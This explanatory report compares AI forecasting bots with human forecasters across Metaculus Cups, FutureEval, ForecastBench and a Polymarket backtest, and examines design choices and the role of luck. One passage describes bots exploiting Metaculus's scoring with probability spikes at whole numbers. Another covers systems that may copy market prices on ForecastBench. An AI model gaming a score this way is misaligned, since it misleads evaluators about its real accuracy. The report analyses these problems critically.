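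A bad argument can also mislead the final model, and its mistake then decides the forecast. Metaculus' *Strategy Advice from AI Forecasting Bot Makers* collects answers from 37 developers who entered FutureEval in spring 2026. One of them tried using Claude Opus to combine forecasts, but switched it off because it wasn't reliably better than taking the median.

### Preseen

Venia Veselovsky and Theo Summer founded Preseen, whose bot came third in the Spring 2026 Cup. The fullest description of its system is *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions* (Agarwal, 2026), written by an investor who led its seed round. A user enters a question with a deadline and, about fifteen minutes later, gets a probability, which the system keeps updating. Separate agents work from primary records, and the system reconciles their estimates.

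The two Cup questions de Neufville described show why primary records matter. Most forecasters can't read the Ethiopian election results, which are in Amharic, and an agent that monitors Vatican newsletters can find an announcement about the Pope's travels without waiting for a news story.

A short lead like this earns few points. Suppose the agent moves to 95% on a thirty-day question, and the other entrants stay at 60% for three days before catching up. If the event happens, the lead earns the agent under 5 points.

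Veselovsky spent months building the data collection. According to Agarwal, it draws on government databases, satellite imagery, procurement records, diplomatic flight patterns and enrollments at international schools. He says it detected unusual Russian flight activity in December 2025 before anyone had reported it, but he gives no details that would let others check the claim.

Preseen uses separate agents to keep their errors independent. If n agents are equally accurate and the correlation between their errors is r, the variance of their average error, as a share of one agent's, is

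r + (1 − r)/n

With five uncorrelated agents, the variance falls to 20% of a single agent's. With a correlation of 0.8, it falls only to 84%, and even fifty agents would reduce it only to about 80%. Making the agents more independent therefore reduces the variance far more than adding agents that are just as correlated.

It is hard to make agents independent when they use the same model or interpret the question the same way. In Metaculus's collection, one developer describes a bot whose supposedly independent predictors all made the same silly assumption about the resolution criteria. Agents that start from different records may avoid shared gaps in the evidence, but they could still misread the question in the same way.

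Agarwal doesn't name Preseen's models. He says every resolved question gives the company a training example, but he doesn't say that it has fine-tuned a model. He also says Summer built a forecasting tool on GPT-4 in 2022 and abandoned it because it made mathematical errors. The date must be slightly off, since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. In 2025 Summer built the same tool again and won FutureEval's fall contest, which suggests that better models made the old design work.

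In the first months of 2026, Preseen had two bots in FutureEval, Atlas in second place and Chestnut in fifth. Their average scores were almost identical, at about 18.3 points per question. Chestnut finished lower because it answered fewer questions, so their ranks don't show which was better designed. Chestnut had fallen to 40th in the Summer Cup by early July.

### Metaculus's simple bots

Metaculus runs its own bots to show what a language model can do with very little help. Each bot uses one off-the-shelf model and usually one news search service. In the spring 2026 version, the bot searches for news, gives the model a prompt of about thirty lines, collects five forecasts and submits a combination of them.

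The prompt tells the model that it is a professional forecaster interviewing for a job, and gives it the question, the resolution criteria, the news summary and today's date. For a yes-or-no question, the model has to write down how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, and one scenario for each answer. The prompt reminds it that the world usually changes slowly and asks for its forecast as a percentage. Unlike Mantic's March design, the prompt doesn't ask for each scenario's probability or timing.

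The review *AI forecasting in 2026* gives the places of the simple bots in three Cups:

| Season | Model in the simple bot | Its place | Its place among regular forecasters | Mantic's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37th | 37th of 51 | 8th |
| Fall 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23rd | 23rd of 42 | 4th |
| Spring 2026 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 33rd | 33rd of 54 | Between 4th and 10th |
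| Summer 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Ahead of every human |

A short prompt and a news search were enough for a bot to beat most accounts in the Cup, but not most regular forecasters (those who answered more than three quarters of the questions). Mantic finished far ahead of this kind of bot in all three seasons for which both finishing places are known, so its advantage probably isn't just luck.

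It is harder to say how much of that advantage came from Mantic's scaffold, the program around the models. In summer 2025, Mantic used models from three companies, while the simple bot used only Gemini. Mantic could also use more computing power on each question, draw on more sources and rerun its forecasts every day. Any of these could have helped, and a difference in ranking doesn't show how many points each added.

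In its spring FutureEval tests, Metaculus ran eight models twice with the same prompt, once on a standard setting and once with more reasoning. All eight scored higher with more reasoning. That would happen by chance once in 256 times if the setting made no difference and the pairs were independent, but they weren't fully independent because all the bots answered the same questions. GPT-5.1's average rose from 4.6 to 11.3 points, a difference that would add up to about 340 points over fifty Cup questions.

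Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the simple bot's model in the Spring Cup, averaged 8.9 in the same test, 2.4 points behind GPT-5.1. The margins of error overlap, but a gap that size would add up to about 120 points over fifty questions. Some of Mantic's lead over the simple bot could therefore have come from Metaculus entering a model weaker than the best available.

Metaculus sees evidence that scaffolds have become more valuable. Its best simple bot came 2nd of 96 in FutureEval in the second quarter of 2025, then 14th of 134 in the fall and 18th of 173 the following spring. But in both of the last two seasons it placed at about the top 10% of the field. Metaculus also left its own bots unchanged throughout the spring season, while other developers could switch to newer models. Of the ten best-placed developers who answered its survey, nine used GPT-5.4 in their final forecasts.

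Metaculus had earlier estimated that a bot with a good scaffold would forecast as well as a simple bot using a model released about nine months later. By July 2026 that estimate was about nine months old, and several people in the field told Astral Codex Ten that they thought it was too low.

A scaffold's price also limits how often a developer can run it. Alexander paid $8 for a forecast from FutureSearch's system, which used several agents and cited 212 sources within five minutes. At that price, the 7,200 forecasts needed for daily updates throughout a Cup would cost $57,600. A company would pay less to run its own system, but a hobbyist would have to choose between thorough research and frequent updates.

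### A hobbyist's winning design

GreeneiBot2 won Metaculus's spring 2026 bots-only tournament, which is separate from the Cup. It averaged 18.9 points over 288 questions, while manticAI averaged 16.0, though the margins of error overlap. Of the three best-placed developers, one was Preseen and the other two were hobbyists, so GreeneiBot2's maker must be a hobbyist.

GreeneiBot2's code isn't public, but Metaculus has passed on the maker's description. The bot is a Python program that runs several kinds of research at once. It gets news and longer research reports from AskNews, uses two research models from Perplexity, and searches with GPT-5. It then makes several forecasts and combines them. Metaculus doesn't claim that any of these features explains the win.

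GreeneiBot2 also takes screenshots of the pages that will be used to resolve a question and has GPT-5 or a browser-control tool process them. A screenshot can capture figures that load after a page opens, which simple web readers often miss.

For questions with numerical answers, the program builds a probability curve that can include spikes at particular values. Spikes make sense when only some values are possible, but Metaculus found that some developers had used them to exploit its scoring. For example, if a question asked how many aircraft Airbus will deliver in a month, and Metaculus scored it as if fractions were possible, a bot could squeeze the probability around each whole number into a quarter of the space. The curve would then be four times as high at every possible answer, and the bot would earn about 139 extra points without knowing any more about Airbus.

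People would have to draw such a curve by clicking on a screen, so the trick favored bots. When Metaculus notices the problem, it converts these questions to a format that allows only whole numbers. It hasn't said that GreeneiBot2 gained from the trick, or whether any bot used it in the Summer 2026 Cup.

GreeneiBot2's win in FutureEval shows that one person renting publicly available services can match a funded company at making a single forecast. FutureEval doesn't reward updating forecasts, though, so the same program might not beat Mantic in the Cup.

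The best-placed bot with public code, nostreambot, came 11th with a similar approach. Jan Flatley-Feldman built it from several leading models, and it normally takes the median of their forecasts. It includes Grok because Grok's forecasts tend to differ from the others', as Mantic also found in March.

### What the surveys found

After each season, Metaculus asks developers how they built their bots. Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* compares 33 features with scores in the spring 2026 FutureEval contest, using up to 42 bots that had answered at least 100 questions. None of the results was statistically significant after Metaculus corrected for the number of tests. Some of the correlations, which run from −1 to +1, were:

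| Feature | Correlation with score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 makes the final forecast | +0.42 |
| Checks similar questions or betting markets | +0.34 |
| Reads web pages directly | +0.33 |
| More hours of development | +0.32 |
| Higher cost per question | +0.17 |
| Larger team | +0.02 |
| Combines several models | −0.10 |
| Considers scenarios | −0.10 |
| Combines several forecasts | −0.19 |
| Pushes forecasts towards 0% or 100% | −0.30 |

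Four of the 33 features passed the usual test for significance, but one or two would be expected to pass by chance even if none of them mattered. The GPT-5.4 result, considered alone, had only a 0.7% probability of arising by chance, but it is much less impressive as the strongest of 33 attempts.

The sample also makes real effects harder to see. Prize winners had to answer the survey, so they made up 62% of respondents but only 28% of the contest's participants. The survey therefore mostly compares good bots with good bots. It also doesn't distinguish careful implementations from careless ones, so the small negative figure for scenarios is hardly evidence against Mantic's method. The 33 features didn't include fine-tuning.

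An earlier survey of 39 developers in the fall 2025 contest seems to give clearer evidence for scaffolds. *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey* (grace_mclain, 2026) says that design choices make a much larger difference once everyone uses leading models. The spring figures don't contradict this, but they don't show which choices matter.

The negative figure for pushing forecasts towards 0% or 100%, known as extremizing, fits what several developers reported. The technique can help when forecasters each hold different pieces of evidence, because together they know more than any one of them. One common formula raises the odds to a power:

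new odds = (old odds)ᵃ

With a = 1.5, a forecast of 80% (odds of 4 to 1) becomes 89% (8 to 1). This change gains about 3 points on average if the true probability is 89%, and loses about 3 if it is 80%. Models that have all read the same news summary have little separate evidence to combine, so their average may not need this correction.

Metaculus found no clear winner among search services either when it gave DeepSeek-R1 eleven different research setups in the spring contest. The version with Perplexity's Sonar Pro averaged 3.5 points, with a margin of error of about 5.5, and the one with AskNews averaged 3.2, with a margin of about 3.5. The test was too imprecise to rule out useful differences, and even the bot with no research had a range of plausible scores that overlapped with AskNews's. Every setup used a service that anyone can buy, so the result doesn't cover a private collection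 like Mantic's or Preseen's.

Many developers told Metaculus that finding and understanding the right information mattered more than clever prompts. Several also regretted making their bots more complicated. One developer's bot came 20th in the fall with two search services and three model runs. It fell to about 63rd after the developer added extremizing, community forecasts and stricter error checks. Another developer replaced thirteen model roles, including a proponent and an opponent, with two models and did better than before. Neither change was a controlled test, since the models and the other entrants changed too.

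Some of the largest losses came from simple faults. One developer's bot lost 90 peer points because it didn't assume, as Metaculus intended, that an event hadn't happened yet. That is slightly more than the gap between Mantic and the leading human on 20 August. Another bot used up its daily budget after about four questions and answered 50% to the rest. A company with several engineers can catch such faults sooner, but a description of its models or sources wouldn't show this advantage.

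Teams of bots can also get worse as they grow. In the spring data, Metaculus found that combining the two best bots improved on the best one alone, and that teams of up to ten did about equally well. Larger teams did worse as weaker bots joined. Wilson found a similar pattern in summer, when a team of all 274 bots did much worse than the ten best.

### The designs compared

The table gives the date of each description because developers often change their bots. Mantic and Preseen gave Bright Line Watch written reasoning, but neither has published the program it entered in the Cup.

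| | Mantic | laertes | Cassi | Preseen | Metaculus's simple bots | GreeneiBot2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of description | 2025 to November 2026 | None | July 2026 | July and August 2026 | Spring 2026 | Spring 2026 |
| Models | OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek in summer 2025; unknown in summer 2026 | Unknown | Several; names unknown | Unknown | One off-the-shelf model per bot | GPT-5 for some research; forecasting models unknown |
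| Sources | News, Wikipedia, economic data and others; full list unknown | Unknown | Search results and other data; names unknown | Official records, satellite images, flight data and others | Usually one news search service | AskNews, Perplexity, GPT-5 search, screenshots |
| Runs per forecast | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Several agents; number unknown | Five | Several; number unknown |
| How forecasts are combined | Weighted average in March 2026 tests; unknown in the Cup | Unknown | A final model weighs the reasoning | Reconciles the agents' estimates; exact method unknown | Combines the five runs | Combines the runs; exact method unknown |
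| Fine-tuning | None in the 2025 Cups; unknown in summer 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None | Unknown |
| Human involvement in forecasts | Unknown in the Cup | Unknown in the Cup | Unknown in the Cup | Unknown in the Cup | None described | Banned in FutureEval |
| What is public | Technical posts, some forecasts and reasoning | Contest results | Outline of the method | Outline of the method, some forecasts and reasoning | Code and prompts | Maker's description |

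## How much the result shows

When Mantic came eighth in the Summer 2025 Cup, Ben Wilson, a Metaculus engineer who compares AI systems with people, advised against reading too much into the result. The contest had only about sixty questions. Most entrants were amateurs, and some answered only a few questions. Bots could also update their forecasts far more often than people. The same objections apply to the Summer 2026 Cup. In August, while that season was still running, de Neufville said recent tournaments were more like "exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests. He works with Preseen, so he had a commercial reason to present them as stronger evidence.

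### Luck over sixty questions

Mantic's own scores in the spring FutureEval contest give an idea of how much luck matters. According to Metaculus, manticAI averaged 16.0 points per question, with a margin of error of 4.3. Over the 293 or so questions it answered, that implies a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of about 37 points on a single question. Good and bad luck partly cancel out, so the standard deviation of a total grows only with the square root of the number of questions:

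37 × √60 ≈ 290

An entrant good enough to earn 600 points in an average season would then finish below 350 or above 850 about four times in ten. Such results are probably less common in the Cup, because its scores are averaged over each question's whole period.

Much of this luck doesn't affect the ranking. When something unlikely happens, most good forecasters lose points together, so the difference between two strong forecasters' scores varies less than either one's total. In the same contest, Metaculus compared a team of Pro Forecasters with a team of bots, and the difference between their scores had a standard deviation of about 18 points per question.

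The table applies that figure to two forecasters, one of whom is truly better by 2 points per question. Over sixty questions, that advantage adds up to 120 points, a little less than the gap between first and fifth place on 20 August.

| Period | Questions | Average lead of the better forecaster | Standard deviation of the lead | Chance that the better one finishes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One season | 60 | 120 | 139 | 81% |
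| One year | 180 | 360 | 241 | 93% |
| Five seasons | 300 | 600 | 312 | 97% |

The better forecaster would lose about one season in five. That risk may be higher between two individuals than between two teams, because a team's errors partly cancel out. The order in which laertes, Mantic and the leading people finished is therefore weak evidence of which of them forecasts best.

Luck also makes it harder for a bot to finish above every human. Suppose fifty people are equally good and luck gives each of their totals a standard deviation of 100 points, which roughly matches the table. A bot then has to beat the highest of the fifty totals, which will be about 225 points above their average.

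On the other hand, several good bots entered, and each had a chance. If the five bots and five people in the top ten in late August were all equally good, the chance of bots taking the top two places would be 5/10 × 4/9, or 22%. That would happen about once in four or five seasons, so the result doesn't show that the best bots are better than the best people. It is evidence against the view that they are much worse.

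### Amateurs and regular forecasters

In the three Cups before summer 2026, between 5% and 9% of entrants answered more than three quarters of the questions. If the share was similar this summer, Mantic had between 30 and 65 serious human opponents, not the 676 that Eclibra reported.

However, leaving out the casual entrants would not change Mantic's rank. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus's simple bot ranked the same among regular forecasters as among all entrants in each of those Cups. Everyone who finished above the bot must have been a regular forecaster. Mantic finished above it each time, so its eighth place among 549 entrants in summer 2025 was also eighth place among about 51 regulars.

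Regular forecasters may still not try as hard as they could. The prizes are small, and a skilled person with a job has little reason to spend an evening revising forecasts on thirty open questions. A company that wants a public track record has a stronger incentive to keep its bot running.

### The value of constant updating

Wilson's objection about updating was that a bot could be less accurate than its human rivals and still rank above them, because it forecasts every question early and reacts to news at any hour. In the August standings, the leading human, benshindel, had 94% as many points as laertes. If the two had earned points at the same rate but benshindel had covered only 94% of the available time, coverage alone would explain the gap. Skipping every question that opened in one week of a seventeen-week season would reduce coverage by about 6%. Benshindel may have covered everything,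 in which case the gap has another cause.

Mantic's customers may not care whether a good forecast comes from insight or from diligence. Anthony Vassalo, who co-directs the forecasting initiative at RAND, a US think tank, said in 2025 that human forecasters would need months to make a first forecast on all the questions he needed answered. He needed an AI only as good as the crowd, not as good as a superforecaster. By that standard, Mantic improved quickly. It finished five places below the community prediction in the Summer 2025 Cup and beat it in the fall.

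The objection is serious if the question is whether the system reasons better than a person with the same information. FutureEval is a better test of this because it gives no credit for updating, and in spring 2026 manticAI finished below all ten Pros there. Its average, which had a margin of error of about 8 points, was about 6 points below the lowest-placed Pro's, so luck could explain that gap. Luck is a much less convincing explanation for the 12-point gap between Mantic and the highest-placed Pro. Constant updating therefore probably did contribute to Mantic's place in the Cup, at least in the spring.

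### Will it happen again?

One good season could be a fluke, but Mantic has finished in the top ten of four Cups in a row. Suppose it were only as good as the average regular forecaster, so that every place among the regulars was equally likely. Its chance of coming at least eighth of 51 would be 16%. For fourth of 42 the chance is 10%, and for the top ten of 54 it is 19%. The number of regulars in summer 2026 isn't known, but with fifty of them, the chance of finishing first or second would be 4%. Multiplying these gives

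0.16 × 0.10 × 0.19 × 0.04 ≈ 0.0001

or about one in 10,000. People pay attention to Mantic because it did well, which makes the figure look more impressive than it is. If twenty similar bots had entered all four Cups, the chance that at least one of them would have such a run would be about one in 500. Luck is still a poor explanation for the whole record. The calculation shows only that Mantic is better than an average regular forecaster, though. It doesn't show that Mantic is better than the best ones.

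The best bot's place has also risen steadily, whoever built it. In the contest before the Summer 2025 Cup, the top bot, which Metaculus had built on OpenAI's o1 model, came 25th. After that, the best bot came 8th, 4th, 3rd and 1st. Developers switch to better language models as they come out, so a bot will probably finish near the top again even if Mantic's doesn't.

Individual bots are less reliable. Preseen's bot, for example, did worse in summer than in spring. The next evidence on Mantic will come from the Fall 2026 Cup, which Metaculus has scheduled to run until 1 January 2027.

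### Bots against Pro Forecasters

Metaculus designed its Pro comparisons to avoid most of these problems. In the spring 2026 version, ten paid Pros had three days to forecast each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots forecast during the last hour and a half of that period, and Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from them to prevent copying.

Metaculus then combined each group into a team. On a yes-or-no question, the team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten bots by their results on other questions, so that bots which had merely been lucky on the shared questions would not get onto the team. The score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what happened:

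head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

A negative score means the Pros did better. Metaculus has published this comparison for six seasons.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to +1.0 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
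| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to +2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −6.5 to +6.0 |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 82% as much probability as the Pros did. By summer 2026 that figure was 99.7%. The bots showed no clear progress in the first four comparisons, and then almost the whole gap closed between mid-2025 and early 2026. Metaculus ran no Pro comparison in the fall of 2025, so it isn't clear how suddenly this happened. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) presented the spring result on 2 September, around when the Summer Cup ended.

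For the summer season, Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935. If the two teams were equally good, a gap of at least 0.26 points would appear by chance 93.5% of the time. The table's last interval is estimated from that p-value. The summer result is closer to zero than the spring result, but its interval is wider, so it is less precise. Either the Pros or the bots could really be 6 points per question better. Over sixty Cup questions, that would add up to 360 points, so the test could easily have missed a difference large enough to decide a Cup.

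An average near zero can also hide differences in how the two teams forecast. In the spring, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. The bots were ahead by an average of 3.5 points on questions with numerical answers, but behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. Metaculus warns that these samples are small. Its system also rejects numerical forecasts that put almost no probability within the expected range, so the bots lost no points for their very worst ones. People can't enter such forecasts through the website either.

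The comparison between individuals is less favorable to the bots. In the spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot. Within a year that number fell to four, but the best bot still finished fifth in the summer, and Pros took six of the top ten places.

A team of bots can match the Pros more easily than a single bot can. In the spring, the leading bot scored −4.5 against the Pro team, while the ten bots together scored −1.3. The Cup ranks single bots, which is one reason to be careful about using the team results to support Mantic's result.

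Mantic placed fourth among the spring bots, which almost certainly put it on the team of ten. It isn't clear whether Mantic was among the 274 bots that entered in the summer, so the summer comparison may include none of its forecasts. The comparison still supports the general claim that the best bots now forecast about as well as Pros on short-term questions.

The Pros may have used AI too. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes an experiment with 991 people in which those who had an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo forecast 24% to 28% more accurately. If Pros now use much better models for research, the bots have caught up with people whose own forecasts are also improving because of better models.

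### ForecastBench

The other main comparison with top human forecasters is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In July 2026, the institute judged that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters there. Cassi AI's system ranked highest, followed by systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. The institute didn't name Mantic among them, but some entries are anonymous, so Mantic could still have taken part.

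ForecastBench has two kinds of questions. A program generates "dataset" questions from series such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. "Market" questions come from betting markets and forecasting sites, including Metaculus. By May, AI systems had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions. In July, Cassi's system became the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

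The institute tested the hypothesis that each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-values were 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems, which are not low enough to rule out equal accuracy. As with the Pros, failing to rule it out is weaker than having evidence for it. The institute says its results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

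The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in 2024, so they answered different questions from the AI systems. The institute therefore has to estimate how difficult each set was, and it acknowledges that the estimate becomes less reliable over time. The new round with superforecasters that it planned for the fall of 2026 should be more informative than the July ranking.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to the questions themselves. Good Judgment sells forecasts made by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but some of its criticisms are easy to check. One of the institute's examples of a market question is whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record. A forecaster can answer that mostly from climate data, so it hardly tests judgment about unusual events. Good Judgment says its clients ask about new geopolitical situations and emerging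 risks, where there is little data.

Good Judgment's more serious objection is that systems can copy the market. On market questions, ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price. If the price implies a 70% chance and a system answers 70%, it will be exactly as accurate as the market without doing any forecasting. The institute itself had earlier found a nearly perfect correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the market's.

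*The Copier Line* measures how much this matters by comparing every forecaster on the benchmark with one who simply repeats the market price. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did worse than the price-copier, and none was demonstrably better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters both scored slightly above it, about one point apart from each other. Ranking above the superforecasters on these questions may therefore be weak evidence of independent judgment, since it may only show that both are close to a good market price.

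Copying is a smaller problem in the Cup, because Mantic beat the community prediction there in the fall of 2025. It is also a smaller problem in the Pro comparisons, because the bots couldn't see the Pros' forecasts.

### The Polymarket backtest

Mantic has reportedly also compared its forecasts with prices in more than 4,000 resolved Polymarket markets. Its system was reportedly more accurate than the price in markets with little trading, but had no advantage in those with more than about $100,000 in trading volume.

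That pattern is plausible because when many people have money at stake, someone has usually read the relevant document and moved the price. In a small market, the last trade may be days old, so a system that has read this morning's news can easily beat the price. But that advantage is hard to profit from, because a bet of a few thousand dollars can move a small market's price to the system's forecast.

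The main strength of this test is its large number of markets. If the gap between two log scores has a standard deviation of 0.5, the margin of error is about 13 points per question over sixty questions and 1.5 points over 4,000. The second figure is too low, because fifty markets on one election don't provide fifty independent results. Even so, a backtest can measure an advantage much more precisely than a season of the Cup.

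Adding more questions doesn't correct for leaked answers, because a leak biases every estimate in the same direction. It isn't clear how Mantic kept later information out of this test or which models it used. If it used only its dated sources, and only models whose training ended before the markets resolved, the test would be reasonably well protected against leaks.

Leaks are hard to remove completely. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites the developers of another system, AIA Forecaster, who found later information in 1.65% of their search results. A forecast may draw on dozens of results. With fifty, and leaks spread evenly, 56% of forecasts would include at least one leak. Many leaks would not reveal the outcome, and in practice they probably cluster on a few questions. Telling a model to ignore information about the outcome doesn't solve the problem either. The same review describes an experiment,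 *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, that found a 52% gap in Brier scores between models told to act as if they hadn't seen the outcome and models that actually hadn't.

The reported limit at $100,000 is mildly reassuring about leaks. Heavily traded markets are usually about famous events, and the web is full of later articles about those. If later information had been leaking badly into Mantic's research, its system should have beaten the price in large markets too. Smaller leaks are still possible, and only a live test could rule them out. AIA Forecaster's developers tried one on 64 markets but said it was too small to distinguish their system's accuracy from the market's.

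### Parity by 2029?

In 2025, Deger Turan, the chief executive of Metaculus, predicted that AI would match the best human forecasters by 2029. The Pros had just won their most decisive victory over the bots, by 20 points per question, so it is not clear that 2029 was a cautious estimate.

Later estimates predicted that AI would catch up sooner. *AI forecasting in 2026*, from May, extrapolated from the trend in Metaculus's data that simple bots would overtake the Pros around June 2027. It also reports a similar calculation from ForecastBench data, which put parity with superforecasters at November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten estimated that the best AI systems scored about 31 points on a scale where the top Pros scored 36, and expected parity in about six months.

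Bots had arguably reached parity with human forecasters by spring 2026 on the team comparison, about three years before Turan's date. They hadn't quite matched the best individuals, a stricter standard, by the summer, when four Pros still beat every bot. The Cup result suggests otherwise, but it covers only one season, and Mantic's system had the advantage of constant updating. The remaining gap on short-term questions is small enough that Turan's date now looks too late, unless progress stops or people improve just as fast with AI assistance.

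People have repeatedly underestimated these systems. In the Summer 2025 Cup, Mantic scored about twice what forecasters had expected of the best bot, and a year later they gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning. Two forecasts are too few to prove a bias, especially since events with a 15% chance should happen fairly often. But both errors, like Turan's, were in the same direction.

### Questions that the tests leave out

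All of this evidence, including the Cup's, comes from short-term forecasts. The spring FutureEval questions resolved between January and May. ForecastBench can score only questions that have already resolved, and its preliminary rankings can appear about ten days after a system enters. Mantic says it built its system to forecast up to a year ahead, and none of these contests properly tests the upper end of that range.

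A system that is good at short-term questions won't necessarily be good at long-term ones. Much of a bot's advantage in the Cup comes from finding a document quickly and revising the forecast the same day. For a question about 2031, no such document exists yet. The forecaster has to judge which of today's trends will last, and people may be better or worse at that than language models. Testing this will be slow because a five-year forecast takes five years to score, and by then the developer will have replaced the system that made it.

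Rare disasters are almost as hard to test. If sixty independent events each have a 1% chance of happening, there is a 55% chance that none of them will. If none do, a forecaster who gave each event 0.1% would score slightly better than one who correctly gave each 1%. A season of the Cup therefore can't show whether a system's small probabilities are right, although a government or insurer may care about those most.

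Bright Line Watch may eventually provide evidence on how Mantic compares with a different group of people, experts on American democracy. For six events, it shows the experts' forecasts, and a version corrected for their past pessimism, beside those of Mantic and the other companies. It had not published accuracy scores by August. A fair comparison will have to account for the experts having until 27 July to forecast, about six weeks longer than Mantic.

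None of the contests tests explanations either, so a forecaster can earn a high peer score with an accurate probability and bad reasoning. De Neufville argues that a single probability is often of little use to people who have to make decisions, because they also need to know why something is likely and what would make it less so.

Nobody can check most of Mantic's 100,000 forecasts for S&P 500 companies before about the start of 2028, when the companies will report their full results for 2027. Half of the forecasts will never have an outcome to compare them with, because Mantic made forecasts both for the case where each scenario happens and for the case where it doesn't, and only one of those can occur.
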